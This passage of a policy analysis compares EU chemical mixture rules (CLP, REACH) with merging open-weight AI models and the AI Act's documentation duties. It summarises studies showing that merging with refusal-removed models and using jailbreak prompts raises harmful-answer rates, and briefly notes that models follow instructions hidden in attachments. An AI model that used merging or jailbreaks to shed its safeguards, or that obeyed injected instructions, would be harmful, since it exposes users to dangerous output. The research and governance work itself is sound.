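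The formula can also handle some missing data. Suppose nobody has tested another 30% of the product. When untested ingredients make up more than 10%, the formulator subtracts their percentage from the 100 on the left, which gives (100 − 30) ÷ 0.2 = 350 mg/kg. This amounts to assuming that the untested part is on average as toxic as the rest. The label must also state what percentage of the mixture has unknown acute toxicity.

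A similar statement for merged models would be easy to write and informative. If the student and the start-up published no safety tests, the pharmacy company could at least disclose that two of the merged model's three parts are untested.

### Where the sum fails

Some hazards don't add up in this way. A mixture with at least 0.1% of a known or presumed human carcinogen generally counts as carcinogenic, whatever else it contains. Strong acids, strong bases and some surfactants can damage skin at concentrations below 1%, so the usual sums for skin damage may understate their effect. Ingredients can also strengthen or weaken each other's effects, and CLP requires formulators to take account of reliable evidence that they do. Formulators generally have to test the product for fire and explosion hazards unless they already have adequate information.

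For most health hazards, good test data on the whole mixture override the classification calculated from its ingredients, whether the data show more hazard or less. CLP makes an exception for cancer, genetic mutations and harm to reproduction. A test of the mixture can add one of these hazards to the classification but generally can't remove one that follows from the ingredients. The exception is sensible because an animal study of a diluted carcinogen could easily miss a small increase in cancer.

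Toxicologists rely on addition because experiments support it. *Including a Mixture Allocation Factor in the REACH Revision is Crucial* (Backhaus, Scholze and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 5% of experimental mixture studies found relevant departures from the standard models, which assume that ingredients don't interact. The departures mostly involved a few compounds at high concentrations, as in pesticide formulations and medicines. Such products are deliberate mixtures, so a formulator has more reason to look for interactions than someone studying traces of hundreds of chemicals in a river.

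The paper is mainly about chemicals that end up together by chance, in a river or in a person's body. A supplier normally assesses its substance as if it were the only one present, and may let the risk ratio rise to 1. If five substances each reach a ratio of 0.4, their combined ratio is 2. Backhaus and colleagues therefore propose a "mixture allocation factor" that limits each substance to a fraction of the total. With a factor of 5, no substance could exceed 0.2, and the solvent supplier whose spraying scenario had a ratio of 0.4 would have to tighten its conditions. They suggest starting at 5, the lowest value under discussion; the highest is 100.

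The scientists wanted the factor included in the revision of REACH that the Commission has since set aside. *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures* (2026), a European Commission news article from August, leaves open the possibility of later amendments. Either way, the factor would be a poor template for rules on merging, because it is a margin for companies that can't know which other chemicals will be present, whereas the pharmacy company chose its three parts.

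### One set of instructions from several

A paint with eight hazardous ingredients may come with eight exposure scenarios, each with its own requirements for ventilation, gloves and working hours, but the person spraying it needs one set of instructions. The European Chemicals Agency describes three ways to pass on this advice. The formulator can combine it in an annex to the safety data sheet, put it in the main part of the sheet, or attach the relevant scenarios for the separate ingredients. Attaching the scenarios is the least work for the formulator, but the customer then has to reconcile them.

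Formulators can combine the scenarios using Lead Component Identification (LCID), a method published by the European chemical industry association Cefic. It identifies the ingredient that determines how much protection people need. The formulator begins with substances that need special attention at any concentration, such as carcinogens with no safe level. For each of the other ingredients, the formulator divides the concentration by the safe level, separately for breathing, skin contact and other routes of exposure. The ingredient with the highest result is the lead component for that route. For breathing, the formulator also considers how readily each ingredient evaporates. The table uses invented numbers for two solvents that evaporate equally readily.

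| Ingredient | Share of the paint | Safe level in air (mg/m³) | Share ÷ safe level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent A | 30% | 300 | 0.1 |
| Solvent B | 2% | 5 | 0.4 |

Solvent B is the lead component for breathing, although the paint contains 15 times as much of solvent A. The formulator takes the ventilation and masks from solvent B's scenario, assuming that measures strong enough for B will also control A. That assumption is usually reasonable for ventilation but less safe for gloves, because a material that keeps out one solvent may let another through.

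Trade associations have also written short sheets, called SUMIs (safe use of mixtures information), for common products and uses. A paint maker can pick the sheet for spraying in a workshop, check that its conditions are adequate for the ingredients, and attach it to the safety data sheet. Small formulators then don't have to write the advice themselves.

The pharmacy company could also begin by keeping the strictest condition from each model card. If the university had tested its medical model only with a clinician reading every answer, the company could require a pharmacist to do the same. But it couldn't assume that controls for the riskiest model would also cover the others, because merging doesn't keep the models separate.

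### The code on the label

A formulator that sells a mixture with health or physical hazards must also report its composition to the authority that informs poison centres in each country where it sells the product. The notice includes the ingredients, their concentrations, toxicological information and details such as colour and packaging. Concentrations can be given as ranges, but the ranges must be narrow for the more dangerous ingredients. For the 20% ingredient in the cleaning product, the range could span at most three percentage points.

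The label carries a 16-character code, the unique formula identifier, that links the product to this notice. If a child drinks the cleaning product, a parent can phone the poison centre and read out the code, and the centre can look up the recipe without the formulator having to print it on the bottle. The formulator needs a new code if it adds, removes or replaces an ingredient, or changes a concentration to one outside the notified range.

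A formulator that buys a pigment paste with a secret recipe can give the paste's code in its notice, provided the paste's maker has notified the recipe. The same approach would suit merged models well, since people often merge models that are already merges. A code could link the pharmacy company's weights to a confidential list of parents and proportions, but a model's ancestry is harder to trace when nobody has kept such a list.

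### How merging works

Someone who merges models by averaging their parameters can give some models more weight than others. Another common method, task arithmetic, works with changes from the base model. Subtracting the base model's parameters from a fine-tune's gives a list of changes called a task vector. The person merging the models multiplies each task vector by a chosen strength and adds the results to the base:

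merged model = base + sum of (strength × task vector)

Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in the medical fine-tune, 0.42 in the arithmetic one and 0.52 in the Italian one. The changes are +0.06, −0.08 and +0.02. Added at full strength, they sum to zero, so the merged parameter is 0.50, the same as in the base model. A simple average of the three fine-tuned models also gives 0.50. If the medical model depended on that +0.06, the merged model loses some of what the medical fine-tuning added.

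Other methods are designed to reduce such conflicts. TIES first discards small changes, which might remove the +0.02. It then compares the remaining increases and decreases for each parameter and keeps only the changes in the stronger direction. Here it would keep the arithmetic model's −0.08 and drop the medical model's +0.06. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) explains TIES in detail. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

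Merging works at all mainly because the parts start from the same base model, according to Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. A network's internal units have no natural order, so two models trained separately may store the same feature in different places, and averaging them would mix unrelated numbers. Fine-tunes of one base keep the units in their original roles and usually stay close together. Song and Zheng give a standard bound on the error from averaging two trained models:

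loss of the merged model − average loss of the two parents ≤ (L ÷ 8) × distance²

Loss measures error on a task, distance is how far apart the two sets of parameters are, and L is an upper limit on how sharply the loss can curve. If the parents are twice as far apart, the possible damage is four times as large. The formula is of limited use to a formulator because L is hard to establish for a large model, and a low loss on a task doesn't show that a model refuses dangerous requests. Song and Zheng say that a complete theory of which abilities survive merging "remains elusive".

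Merging also takes almost no compute. Merging three fine-tunes of an 8-billion-parameter model by task arithmetic takes about nine operations per parameter, or 7 × 10¹⁰ in total. The model uses about as many to generate five tokens of text. A trigger based on training compute would therefore never apply to a merge of other people's fine-tunes, unless regulators also counted the compute used to train the component models.

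The benefits of merging can be small too. For each of four base models, Hitit and colleagues merged random selections from 12 public fine-tunes, using six methods. Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably improved on the base model, and its average gain was generally under 1%.

### Checking what is in the file

Like a formulator, someone merging models needs to know that the ingredients match their labels. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) tested whether each of 80 randomly chosen public adapters had exactly the model under test as its base and changed the weights by more than a trivial amount. Only six passed both of these basic checks. Among the adapters that would load, 66% had a mismatched base model.

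The mismatch can make a merged model much less accurate. In one experiment with Llama 3.1, merging only adapters that had passed the checks lowered the model's score on school mathematics by 9.2 percentage points. Adding two faulty adapters increased the drop to 21.7 points. Nearly all of the increase came from one adapter, which its developer had trained on Llama 3 instead of 3.1. The other changed almost nothing and had no effect. The pharmacy company could make the same mistake if the start-up had built its Italian model on an earlier release.

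The experiments also tested dilution. Merging four sound adapters at full strength cut the mathematics score from 70.7% to 60.3%. If the damage were proportional to the dose, merging them at half strength would have cut the score by about 5 points, but the score fell by only 0.2. Dilution helped more than a proportional rule would predict, which benefits the person merging the adapters but makes such a rule unreliable.

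Aharon and colleagues point out that an adapter can pass both checks and still be harmful. They compare the checks to provenance and treat safety as a separate problem.

### Whether a merge inherits the safety of its parts

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues gave early evidence that ordinary merging could pass on a poorly aligned model's faults to the merged model, even when the other models were well aligned. They proposed adding examples of safe behaviour to the merging process. They tested safety with fixed harmful requests, and later researchers have shown that such tests can miss a lot.

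In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged each of three base models with either a mathematics fine-tune or a model altered to stop refusing requests. They used four methods and five merge strengths, which produced 120 merges, and sent each merge 400 harmful requests. Before merging, the Qwen and Llama models gave harmful answers to 20% and 17% of the requests. Adding the mathematics fine-tune reduced these rates, though mostly because of how the graders scored requests for copyrighted text. Adding the altered model raised them to as much as 61% and 54%.

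The Mistral model behaved differently, starting at 48% and getting worse with both additions, to between 51% and 65%. The same kind of mathematics training therefore seemed harmful on this base but not on the other two. Results from the four methods differed by at most 3.5 percentage points, so the choice of method hardly mattered.

Ma and colleagues then used publicly known jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. The mathematics merges of Qwen and Llama had looked about equally safe on plain requests, but on disguised ones Qwen's gave harmful answers 66–76% of the time and Llama's 22–24%. A Gemma merge gave harmful answers to 2% of plain requests and 60% of disguised ones, but the base model alone did so for 64% of the disguised ones. The pharmacy company could therefore inherit a weakness that none of the three fine-tuners had introduced.

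A merge can also lose one kind of safety while keeping another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small Gemma model to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-point scale, and another to refuse harmful requests. They merged the two with equal weights, using four methods. The table compares the scores from the simplest method, which averages the models' parameters, with the average of the two parents' scores.

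| Test | Grading model | Refusing model | Average of the two scores | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades harm correctly | 77.0% | 0.8% | 38.9% | 12.7% |
| Refuses disguised harmful requests | 0.8% | 88.0% | 44.4% | 81.1% |

An additivity formula for merges would have been badly wrong in both rows. The merged model refused almost as often as its refusing parent, but it graded harm less accurately than random guessing among four options. The other three methods gave similar results, with refusal rates between 81% and 85% and grading accuracy no higher than 12.9%.

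The refusing model had trained on about 29 times as many examples, and its parameters had changed four to five times as much. Choudhary and colleagues think this difference in the size of the changes explains most of the result. But when they cut the refusal data to match, the models merged by three of the four methods still graded correctly at most 10.5% of the time. The model merged by the fourth method, which combines DARE and TIES, recovered to 20% but refused only 29% of harmful requests. They tested one small model and one pair of skills, so the figures may not hold for larger models. The result is still a warning for the pharmacy company, because its assistant must tell a worried parent's question about an overdose from a dangerous request, and a merged model that refused both would do well on a test of refusals.

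Mixing a fine-tuned model with its own base also affects some risks more than others. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that blending instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models back towards their bases lowered their scores on a test of toxic language but left their scores for hazardous knowledge roughly unchanged. The paper argues that such a blend is at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. Even if that is true, the argument doesn't extend to merges of several fine-tunes. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) demonstrates that models that pass safety tests individually can be unsafe once merged.

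Merging can also make a model safer. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduced the loss of safety while improving performance on the new task. *SafeMERGE* (2025) describes a version that merges only some layers. When this was tested on a Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned for mathematics, the merged model gave fewer harmful answers than the original model and did slightly better at mathematics than the fine-tuned one.

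### Calculated or measured

Several groups have looked for measurements that would predict how a merge turns out. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image model for 20 tasks, giving 190 possible pairs to merge. They combined 28 measurements of each pair, such as how similar the changes to the parameters were, into a score for predicting the merged model's accuracy. The correlation between score and accuracy was between 0.45 and 0.70, depending on the merging method, so the score explained roughly a fifth to a half of the variation in accuracy. Some measurements were associated with higher accuracy under one method and lower accuracy under another.

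*Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion with language models. It found that how well a fine-tune survives merging depends mainly on the fine-tune itself, and that training survives better when the base model already contained some information about the subject. In one test, the most robust fine-tunes kept their knowledge almost regardless of the other fine-tunes in the merge. Zhou and colleagues object that this work relied mainly on one merging method and one type of adapter.

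The result from Choudhary and colleagues fits Rahamim's account fairly well, since the base model already refused 29% of disguised harmful requests but graded almost none correctly. But Rahamim and colleagues measured robustness by testing many trial merges. A fine-tuner could publish a robustness score to help others choose parts for a merge, but it would measure how well a skill survives merging, not whether the finished merge is safe.

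Ma and colleagues tried to predict safety directly from the parameters. Their check easily recognised the altered model used in their merges, but it missed another model that someone had trained to stop refusing by a different method. Merging that second model into Qwen raised the rate of harmful answers from 20% to 47%. They also tried to predict the size of the effect but found no relationship distinguishable from chance.

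At present, a merged model's risk has to be measured. Chemists can calculate a mixture's acute toxicity from its ingredients because harm rises with dose on a common scale and strong interactions are rare. In merges, doubling the strength of the parts has made the loss of accuracy 50 times as large, and a skill has almost disappeared when averaged with another. A model's different risks also have no common scale. A future formula might work for a narrow class of merges, but no current formula could replace a test.

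Information about the parts is still useful because it can rule out a bad merge before anyone tests it. The pharmacy company should check that all three fine-tunes have the same base and ask what their authors tested. CLP's treatment of carcinogens suggests a further rule that a good score on a standard test would not be enough to clear a merge containing a part whose author removed its refusals. Ma and colleagues' results support such caution, since merges that did well on plain requests often failed on disguised ones. The rule would need an exception for people who merge an unsafe fine-tune with its original to repair it, but they would have to show with stronger tests that the repair had worked.

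Only the company that makes the merge can test it. People can make 220 combinations of three from 12 fine-tunes, even before they choose how much weight to give each one, so the university can't test every merge that might include its medical model.

CLP's rule for similar mixtures might save the company some work later. If it found two strengths of the same merge safe in tests, a strength between them would probably be safe too, although nobody has shown that this holds in general. A different Italian fine-tune would be a new ingredient, and the company would have to repeat the tests. These should include disguised requests and questions in Italian that pharmacists receive about children's doses and dangerous combinations of medicines. The company should put the same questions to the three parents and the base model, so that when the merge gives a wrong dose, the company can check whether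 the university's model gives the same answer.

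## Safety information passed down and up the chain

Before the pharmacy company tests its merged model, it needs to find out what the university, the student and the start-up know about the parts. The AI Act doesn't oblige any of the three to share this information, because none of them used nearly enough compute to become a provider. A paint maker is better off because REACH requires its suppliers to send safety information with hazardous ingredients. REACH also requires the paint maker to report back if it learns something its suppliers may not know.

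### What suppliers have to send

Title IV of REACH, *Information in the Supply Chain* (2018), contains most of these rules. Under Article 31, the supplier of a hazardous chemical must provide the safety data sheet free of charge, no later than the day of the first delivery. If the supplier had to write a chemical safety report, the sheet must agree with it and include the relevant exposure scenarios in an annex.

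Article 32 covers chemicals that don't need a safety data sheet. The supplier must still tell the customer about any restriction on the substance, any official decision to permit or refuse its use, and anything else the supplier knows that the customer needs to choose protective measures.

Suppliers must update this information "without delay" when they learn of a new hazard or of anything that may change the protective measures, or when authorities restrict the substance or decide on a permit. They must then send the new version to everyone they supplied in the previous 12 months. If a solvent maker learns that its product can damage hearing, it writes to the paint maker, which revises its own sheet and writes to the car workshop. Each supplier warns only its own customers, so nobody needs a list of everyone in the chain. However, a customer who bought a drum 13 months ago and still uses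 it may not receive the warning.

Article 36 requires every manufacturer, importer, downstream user and distributor to keep the information it needs for its duties until at least ten years after it last made, imported, supplied or used the chemical. If the firm closes, whoever winds it up or takes it over must keep the information instead.

### What users must report and what they may keep secret

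Article 34 requires users to send two kinds of information to their suppliers. If workers in the car workshop develop a rash that the safety data sheet doesn't mention, and this is new information about a hazard, the workshop must tell the paint maker, whatever it was using the paint for. If the recommended gloves soften after ten minutes, the workshop must report that too, but only if its use of the paint is an identified use. A distributor between the two firms must pass the information on.

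Article 37(2) of REACH gives a downstream user the right, but not the duty, to tell its supplier in writing how it uses a chemical, so that the use can become an identified use. A user that does this must give enough detail for the supplier to write an exposure scenario. A distributor must pass this information up the chain, while a formulator can either pass it up or write the scenario itself. *Information in the Supply Chain*, a guide from the Irish regulator HSA, describes sending information up the chain as a right for customers and, in some cases, an obligation.

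Firms can protect trade secrets because telling a supplier how they use a chemical is a right rather than a duty. To write an exposure scenario, the supplier may need to know the chemical's concentration, the temperature of a bath and how long parts spend in it, and the supplier may also sell to the firm's competitors. A firm that doesn't want to share these details can do any required assessment itself.

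Firms have a much weaker case for keeping a hazard secret than for keeping a use secret, because other customers may face the same danger without knowing it. A workshop can also report that a product caused a rash without describing how it sprays the product. The rule on reporting problems with protective measures, such as gloves, is narrower, probably because such a report could reveal a use that the firm has kept to itself. As a result, suppliers may learn least about the most unusual uses. Inspectors would have to check whether chemical users actually report back.

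This division would suit AI models fairly well. Under a rule like Article 34, the bookkeeping company would have to tell the developer that the model sometimes follows instructions hidden in attachments, but it would not have to disclose its software or its clients' names. If fine-tuning made the hospital's model recommend urgent care less often, the hospital could report this without sharing any patient's letter.

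A warning about a model can also help an attacker. If every user of a model is told which hidden instructions work on it, fraudsters learn them too, while a warning that a solvent causes a rash does little harm. Reports of such flaws would therefore have to go privately to the developer first. Even after a quick repair, old copies of an open-weight model would remain in use, so the developer would still have to decide how much to tell the people running them.

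### What model developers owe the businesses that build on them

The AI Act's nearest counterpart to the safety data sheet is the documentation described in Article 53(1)(b). According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers of general-purpose models must make it available to businesses that intend to build the model into AI systems. It must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission's FAQ adds that providers must supply it without waiting for a request.

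The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply, includes a standard form for this documentation. The form gives downstream businesses the model's intended or prohibited uses, the kinds of system it suits, its inputs and outputs, and the general origin of its training data. A field called "model dependencies" lists any general-purpose models that the developer modified to make this one. Signatories also agree to answer further questions from these businesses within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances.

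The form is weaker than a safety data sheet on evidence of harm, the most important subject here. A safety data sheet must have a section on toxicology, but the AI Act expressly requires evaluation results only in a separate file that authorities can request. A business could therefore learn that a developer intends its model for customer support without learning how often it gave harmful answers in tests. The Code requires signatories to keep the documentation up to date, but not to send each new version to earlier recipients. Signatories must keep old versions for ten years from the model's release, whereas under REACH the ten years run from the last supply or use, so the records of a long-lived model could disappear while people are still running it.

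Information about problems goes mainly to the authorities. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, which the European Commission interprets to include theft of the weights and malfunctions that lead to serious harm. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Neither the reporting duty nor these requests require anyone to warn the next company in the chain.

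The European Commission's complaints channel doesn't fill this gap, because it is for breaches of the law rather than newly discovered hazards. *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) says that complainants must identify themselves and explain why they qualify. A start-up that fine-tunes a model and publishes only the weights wouldn't qualify, because the definition of a downstream provider in Springlex's copy of the legal text, *Article 89 Monitoring actions*, covers only providers of AI systems.

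### An exemption at the first link

Many developers of open-weight models don't have to provide this documentation. Article 53(2) exempts a provider if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage. The exemption covers documentation for both authorities and downstream businesses. It doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, and exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

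The argument for the exemption is that openness already provides transparency. The European Commission says that public usage information must cover at least the model's inputs, outputs, capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a system. So exempt developers can't publish the weights alone. But they don't have to answer a customer's questions, and the minimum doesn't require them to name a parent model. A modifier also can't learn from the weights which dangers the developer tested for, just as a buyer can't learn the results of an animal study from a sample of solvent.

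A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research, or if it requires a company to get further permission once its users exceed a certain number. Meta's Llama licences probably don't qualify, because they require this permission above 700 million monthly users. A licence can still qualify if it bans uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, provided the ban is proportionate.

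Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found that 61.4% had permissive open-source licences. Some of these models are too small to count as general-purpose, so this figure doesn't show how many developers the exemption frees from a duty. But Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the list, mostly under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba probably doesn't have to give documentation under Article 53(1)(b) to those who build on versions without systemic risk.

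*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports, however, that licences allowing any use account for a falling share of downloads, and that licences with acceptable use policies have mostly replaced them. Whether this brings more developers under the documentation duty depends on how broad those policies are.

The exemption in Article 53(2) would undermine any rule that required modifiers to check the developer's documentation, because many modifiers would have nothing to check. REACH has a similar gap for chemicals that don't need a safety data sheet, but those are mostly the less hazardous ones. Article 53(2) exempts models based on their licence, and the only danger it considers is systemic risk. The simplest repair would be to require exempt developers to publish what they tested and under which conditions. They would only have to write this once, however many people downloaded the model.

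### What reaches the next model

Since the law requires so little, most information about open-weight models travels through model cards, licences and the labels that publishers fill in on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used the labels of 1.86 million models to draw family trees, including one for IBM's Granite 3.1 that contains 147 models over five generations. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) followed licences from models on Hugging Face to applications on the code-sharing site GitHub.

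| What they measured | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a card (Laufer and colleagues) | 1.86 million models | 67% |
| Models with a card (Chae and colleagues) | 500 most-downloaded models | 99.6% |
| Cards with safety-related content (Chae and colleagues) | Same 500 | 75.2% |
| Models that name a base model (Jewitt and colleagues) | 1.92 million models | 29.6% |
| Models that name their training data (Jewitt and colleagues) | Same 1.92 million | 7.1% |
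| Licence differs between parent and child (Laufer and colleagues) | 320,065 parent–child links | 15% |
| Model includes its licence text and a copyright notice (Jewitt and colleagues) | 4,077 models labelled with permissive licences | 3.2% |
| Application keeps the model's copyright notice (Jewitt and colleagues) | 2,104 links from models that had one | 5.75% |

The two figures for model cards differ because popular models nearly always have a card. But a card may contain little, and the median card in the larger sample is 238 words long. Chae and colleagues looked for safety-related keywords, so a card could pass with a general disclaimer that the model "may generate harmful content". A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how much governance information its card contained, so demand from users doesn't seem to produce better documentation.

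According to Laufer and colleagues, a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives' cards contain phrases showing that software generated them automatically. These phrases appear on fine-tunes and adapters, so the training software probably writes the text. Since that software has to load the base model, it could probably copy the parent's name and safety warnings into the new card with little extra work.

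Some of the models outside the 29.6% were trained from scratch and have no parent to document, but nobody knows how many. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) found that an undocumented base model was an obstacle to tracing lineage for 40.0% of model producers and 45.3% of users. Both groups checked a model's parentage through its labels and its publisher's reputation instead of technical inspection. Labels can be wrong, as Aharon and colleagues found when they tested adapters against the base models those adapters were supposed to fit.

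An automatic inventory can't fill these gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined component lists generated from models' Hugging Face pages. Every list had the required structure, but the entries on limitations and responsible use were often weak or missing.

The chain is usually short. In the Granite tree, only two of the 18 models derived directly from the base model had derivatives of their own, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 7% of downloads go to models two or more steps from their base. A rule that reliably passed information from a base model to its direct derivatives would therefore help most users.

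### Licences that lose their conditions

Licences mainly grant rights, so a missing copyright notice doesn't mean that a safety warning has been lost. But some developers also use licences to prohibit dangerous uses, and those prohibitions are often missing from the licences of derivatives. Google's Gemma licence bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the terms. Laufer and colleagues found that when a derivative's licence differed from Gemma's, the new one was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such bans. Licence changes across the whole sample also tended to be from restrictive to looser terms.

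The losses continue when developers build applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that 35.5% of steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written for AI, which may ban uses such as surveillance, survived only 4.2% of such steps.

Some restrictions on use are not passed down the chain with the model. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues found no reference to it in the model cards or licences. They doubt that such policies are enforceable, since American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a user could reach only through a link. A use policy on a separate web page is also easy to miss, whereas a chemical supplier that rejects a use as unsafe has to send its reasons with the chemical.

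### Tests that identify a model's parent

If a publisher doesn't name the base model, someone may still be able to identify it from the published model. Developers can prepare for this by adding a watermark, for example by training the model to give a particular answer to a secret question. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes watermarks from fingerprints, which are features that a model already has. Some fingerprinting methods need the model's weights, while others need only its answers, so they also work on a model accessed through a hosting company's service.

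Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave each model 250 fixed factual prompts and recorded which words its later layers favoured. They then compared the lists from different models:

similarity = words on both lists ÷ words on either list

If two lists of ten words have five in common, the similarity is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. Fine-tunes of the same base scored 0.39, and models with no documented relationship scored 0.22. However, models trained separately on identical data scored even higher, at 0.48. Correcting for differences in vocabulary narrowed this gap but didn't reverse it. A high score can therefore indicate shared data rather than shared ancestry.

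A harder test involved identifying the base models of five models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. The correct base ranked first once and second four times. The method still works well after 8-bit quantisation, with a similarity of 0.92 to the original. At 4 bits, the similarity fell as low as 0.82, barely above the 0.81 between the most similar pair of different models. Results like these could justify asking a publisher about a model's origin, but they would be weak evidence for a fine.

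*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) proposes a test with a firmer statistical basis. Models tend to retain recent training examples better than earlier ones, so a derivative's behaviour should still reflect the order of its base model's training data. Because developers shuffle that data at random, an unrelated model's behaviour should show no connection with the order. The tester needs a record of the order, which usually only the original developer has. A record-keeping duty like the one in Article 36 would make this test possible years later.

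Another approach, *Stemma* (2026), uses only models' answers to test whether they are related. It sorts the answers into a fixed set of choices so that changes in wording matter less, and reports separating related from unrelated models more consistently than earlier methods did. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) attempts the more ambitious task of reconstructing a whole family, but its five test trees had only seven to nine models each, making them far smaller than Granite's.

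Even a perfect test would identify only the parent model. The pharmacy company would still need documentation to find out what that model's developer had tested.

### Could model hubs act as distributors?

A chemical distributor passes safety information down to its customers, passes reports of hazards and uses up to its suppliers, and keeps records. It doesn't have to judge whether the chemicals are safe. A hub such as Hugging Face is in a similar position between developers and users, but it isn't the provider of the models that others upload, so giving it a distributor's duties would need new rules.

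Hubs could pass much of this information down automatically. A hub could require publishers to name the base model or declare that there is none, then show the parent's safety warnings on the derivative's page. It could also display the parent's licence next to the new one, much as *Don't Trust the Label* recommends. If a publisher left a field blank, the hub could sometimes fill it from the model's configuration file, an approach that *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) explores. Chae and colleagues suggest signing model cards cryptographically and having the platform copy information about a model's origins into each new version.

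There is some evidence that a site's design affects whether its users include licence information. In Jewitt and colleagues' sample, 74.2% of applications on GitHub had both their licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 3.2% of models on Hugging Face. GitHub's users are used to adding a licence file, while Hugging Face asks for a label on the model card. Hugging Face's policy also calls for a licence file, but the site doesn't enforce this. Application developers may be more careful, so the comparison doesn't prove that the design is responsible. Still, even large organisations did badly on Hugging Face. Only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations had both items.

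A hub could also pass warnings in both directions. If 29.6% of the models on Hugging Face name a base model, that is about 570,000 models whose publishers the hub could notify when the developer of their base reports a hazard. It could also offer publishers a private form for reporting hazards to the developer, and keep a copy of each report in case the developer deletes its page. The hub wouldn't have to verify each report, just as a distributor doesn't repeat a customer's skin test. But a public site would need some protection against false reports, since anyone can open an account.

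People who only download a model are harder to reach. A chemical distributor has its customers' names on its invoices, whereas many open-weight models can be downloaded without an account, and copies circulate outside Hugging Face. The pharmacy company merged its three models on its own computers and published nothing, so Hugging Face wouldn't know the merged model existed. If the university later found that its medical model gave wrong doses for children, Hugging Face could warn the company only if it had a record of the download and a contact address.

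Requiring every user to register would solve part of this problem, but the developer could lose its open-source exemption. The European Commission's guidelines treat collecting personal data as a form of payment unless it serves only the security of the model and brings no commercial gain. A mailing list used solely for hazard warnings might meet that condition, though the guidelines don't say so. Voluntary registration would be safer for the developer, and a company that sells advice to pharmacies would have a good reason to sign up.

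## What inspections of downstream users have found

Even if REACH's duties for chemical users are well designed, they can fail if firms ignore them or can't carry them out. National inspectors have checked compliance in a series of joint campaigns since 2011. Most of the firms they visited had the required documents, but they found much less evidence that the documents were good or that users did much when a document didn't fit their work.

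### Who enforces REACH

ECHA receives registrations and writes guidance, but only the member states can inspect a paint factory or fine its owner. Depending on the country, the inspector may come from a chemicals authority, a labour inspectorate or an environmental agency. Each country also sets its own penalties, so the same breach can bring a fine in one country and a letter of advice in another. Article 126 of REACH requires only that penalties be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

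ECHA hosts a network of these national authorities, the Forum for Exchange of Information on Enforcement. The Forum runs joint projects called REACH-EN-FORCE (REF). Its members agree on a topic and a questionnaire, national inspectors complete the questionnaire when they visit firms, and the Forum publishes the combined results. Five projects are relevant here: REF-2 on formulators, REF-5 on exposure scenarios, REF-9 on permits for the most dangerous substances, REF-12 on imports, and REF-15, which is still in preparation.

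### Formulators in the early years

REF-2 inspectors visited 1,181 firms in 29 countries between May 2011 and March 2012. Most were small or medium-sized, and the project focused on formulators. Inspectors found that 67% of the firms had broken at least one rule (ECHA, *Final report of the second REACH enforcement project published*, 2013).

That figure covers more than downstream users' duties, because more than half of the firms were also manufacturers, importers or distributors, and inspectors checked them against the CLP Regulation on classification and labelling as well as REACH. A firm could therefore count as non-compliant without having broken any rule about using chemicals. For example, 15% had failed to notify ECHA under CLP and 8% had a problem with registration. The findings that 20% had not kept required information and 12% had deficient measures for controlling risk are more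 relevant to downstream use.

Only 3% of the firms had no safety data sheets on site, but 52% of the roughly 4,500 sheets that inspectors examined had faults. In principle, 93% of workers had access to the relevant information, but inspectors put the actual figure at 79%. ECHA thought that industry needed time to learn a complicated new law. That was a fair excuse in 2011, because many substances weren't due for registration until 2013 or 2018.

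### REF-5 and the paperwork for safe use

REF-5 is the most useful project for judging the duties in Title V, because inspectors followed exposure scenarios from the registrant down to the workplace. During 2017 they made 898 inspections in 29 countries. They checked 302 firms as registrants, 270 as formulators or distributors, and 519 as end users, with some firms counted in more than one role. Labour inspectors took part in 325 of the visits to users. According to ECHA's *REF-5 Project Report* (2018), 18% of firms overall had at least one infringement, though the report gives the number of these firms as 168 in one place and 163 in another.

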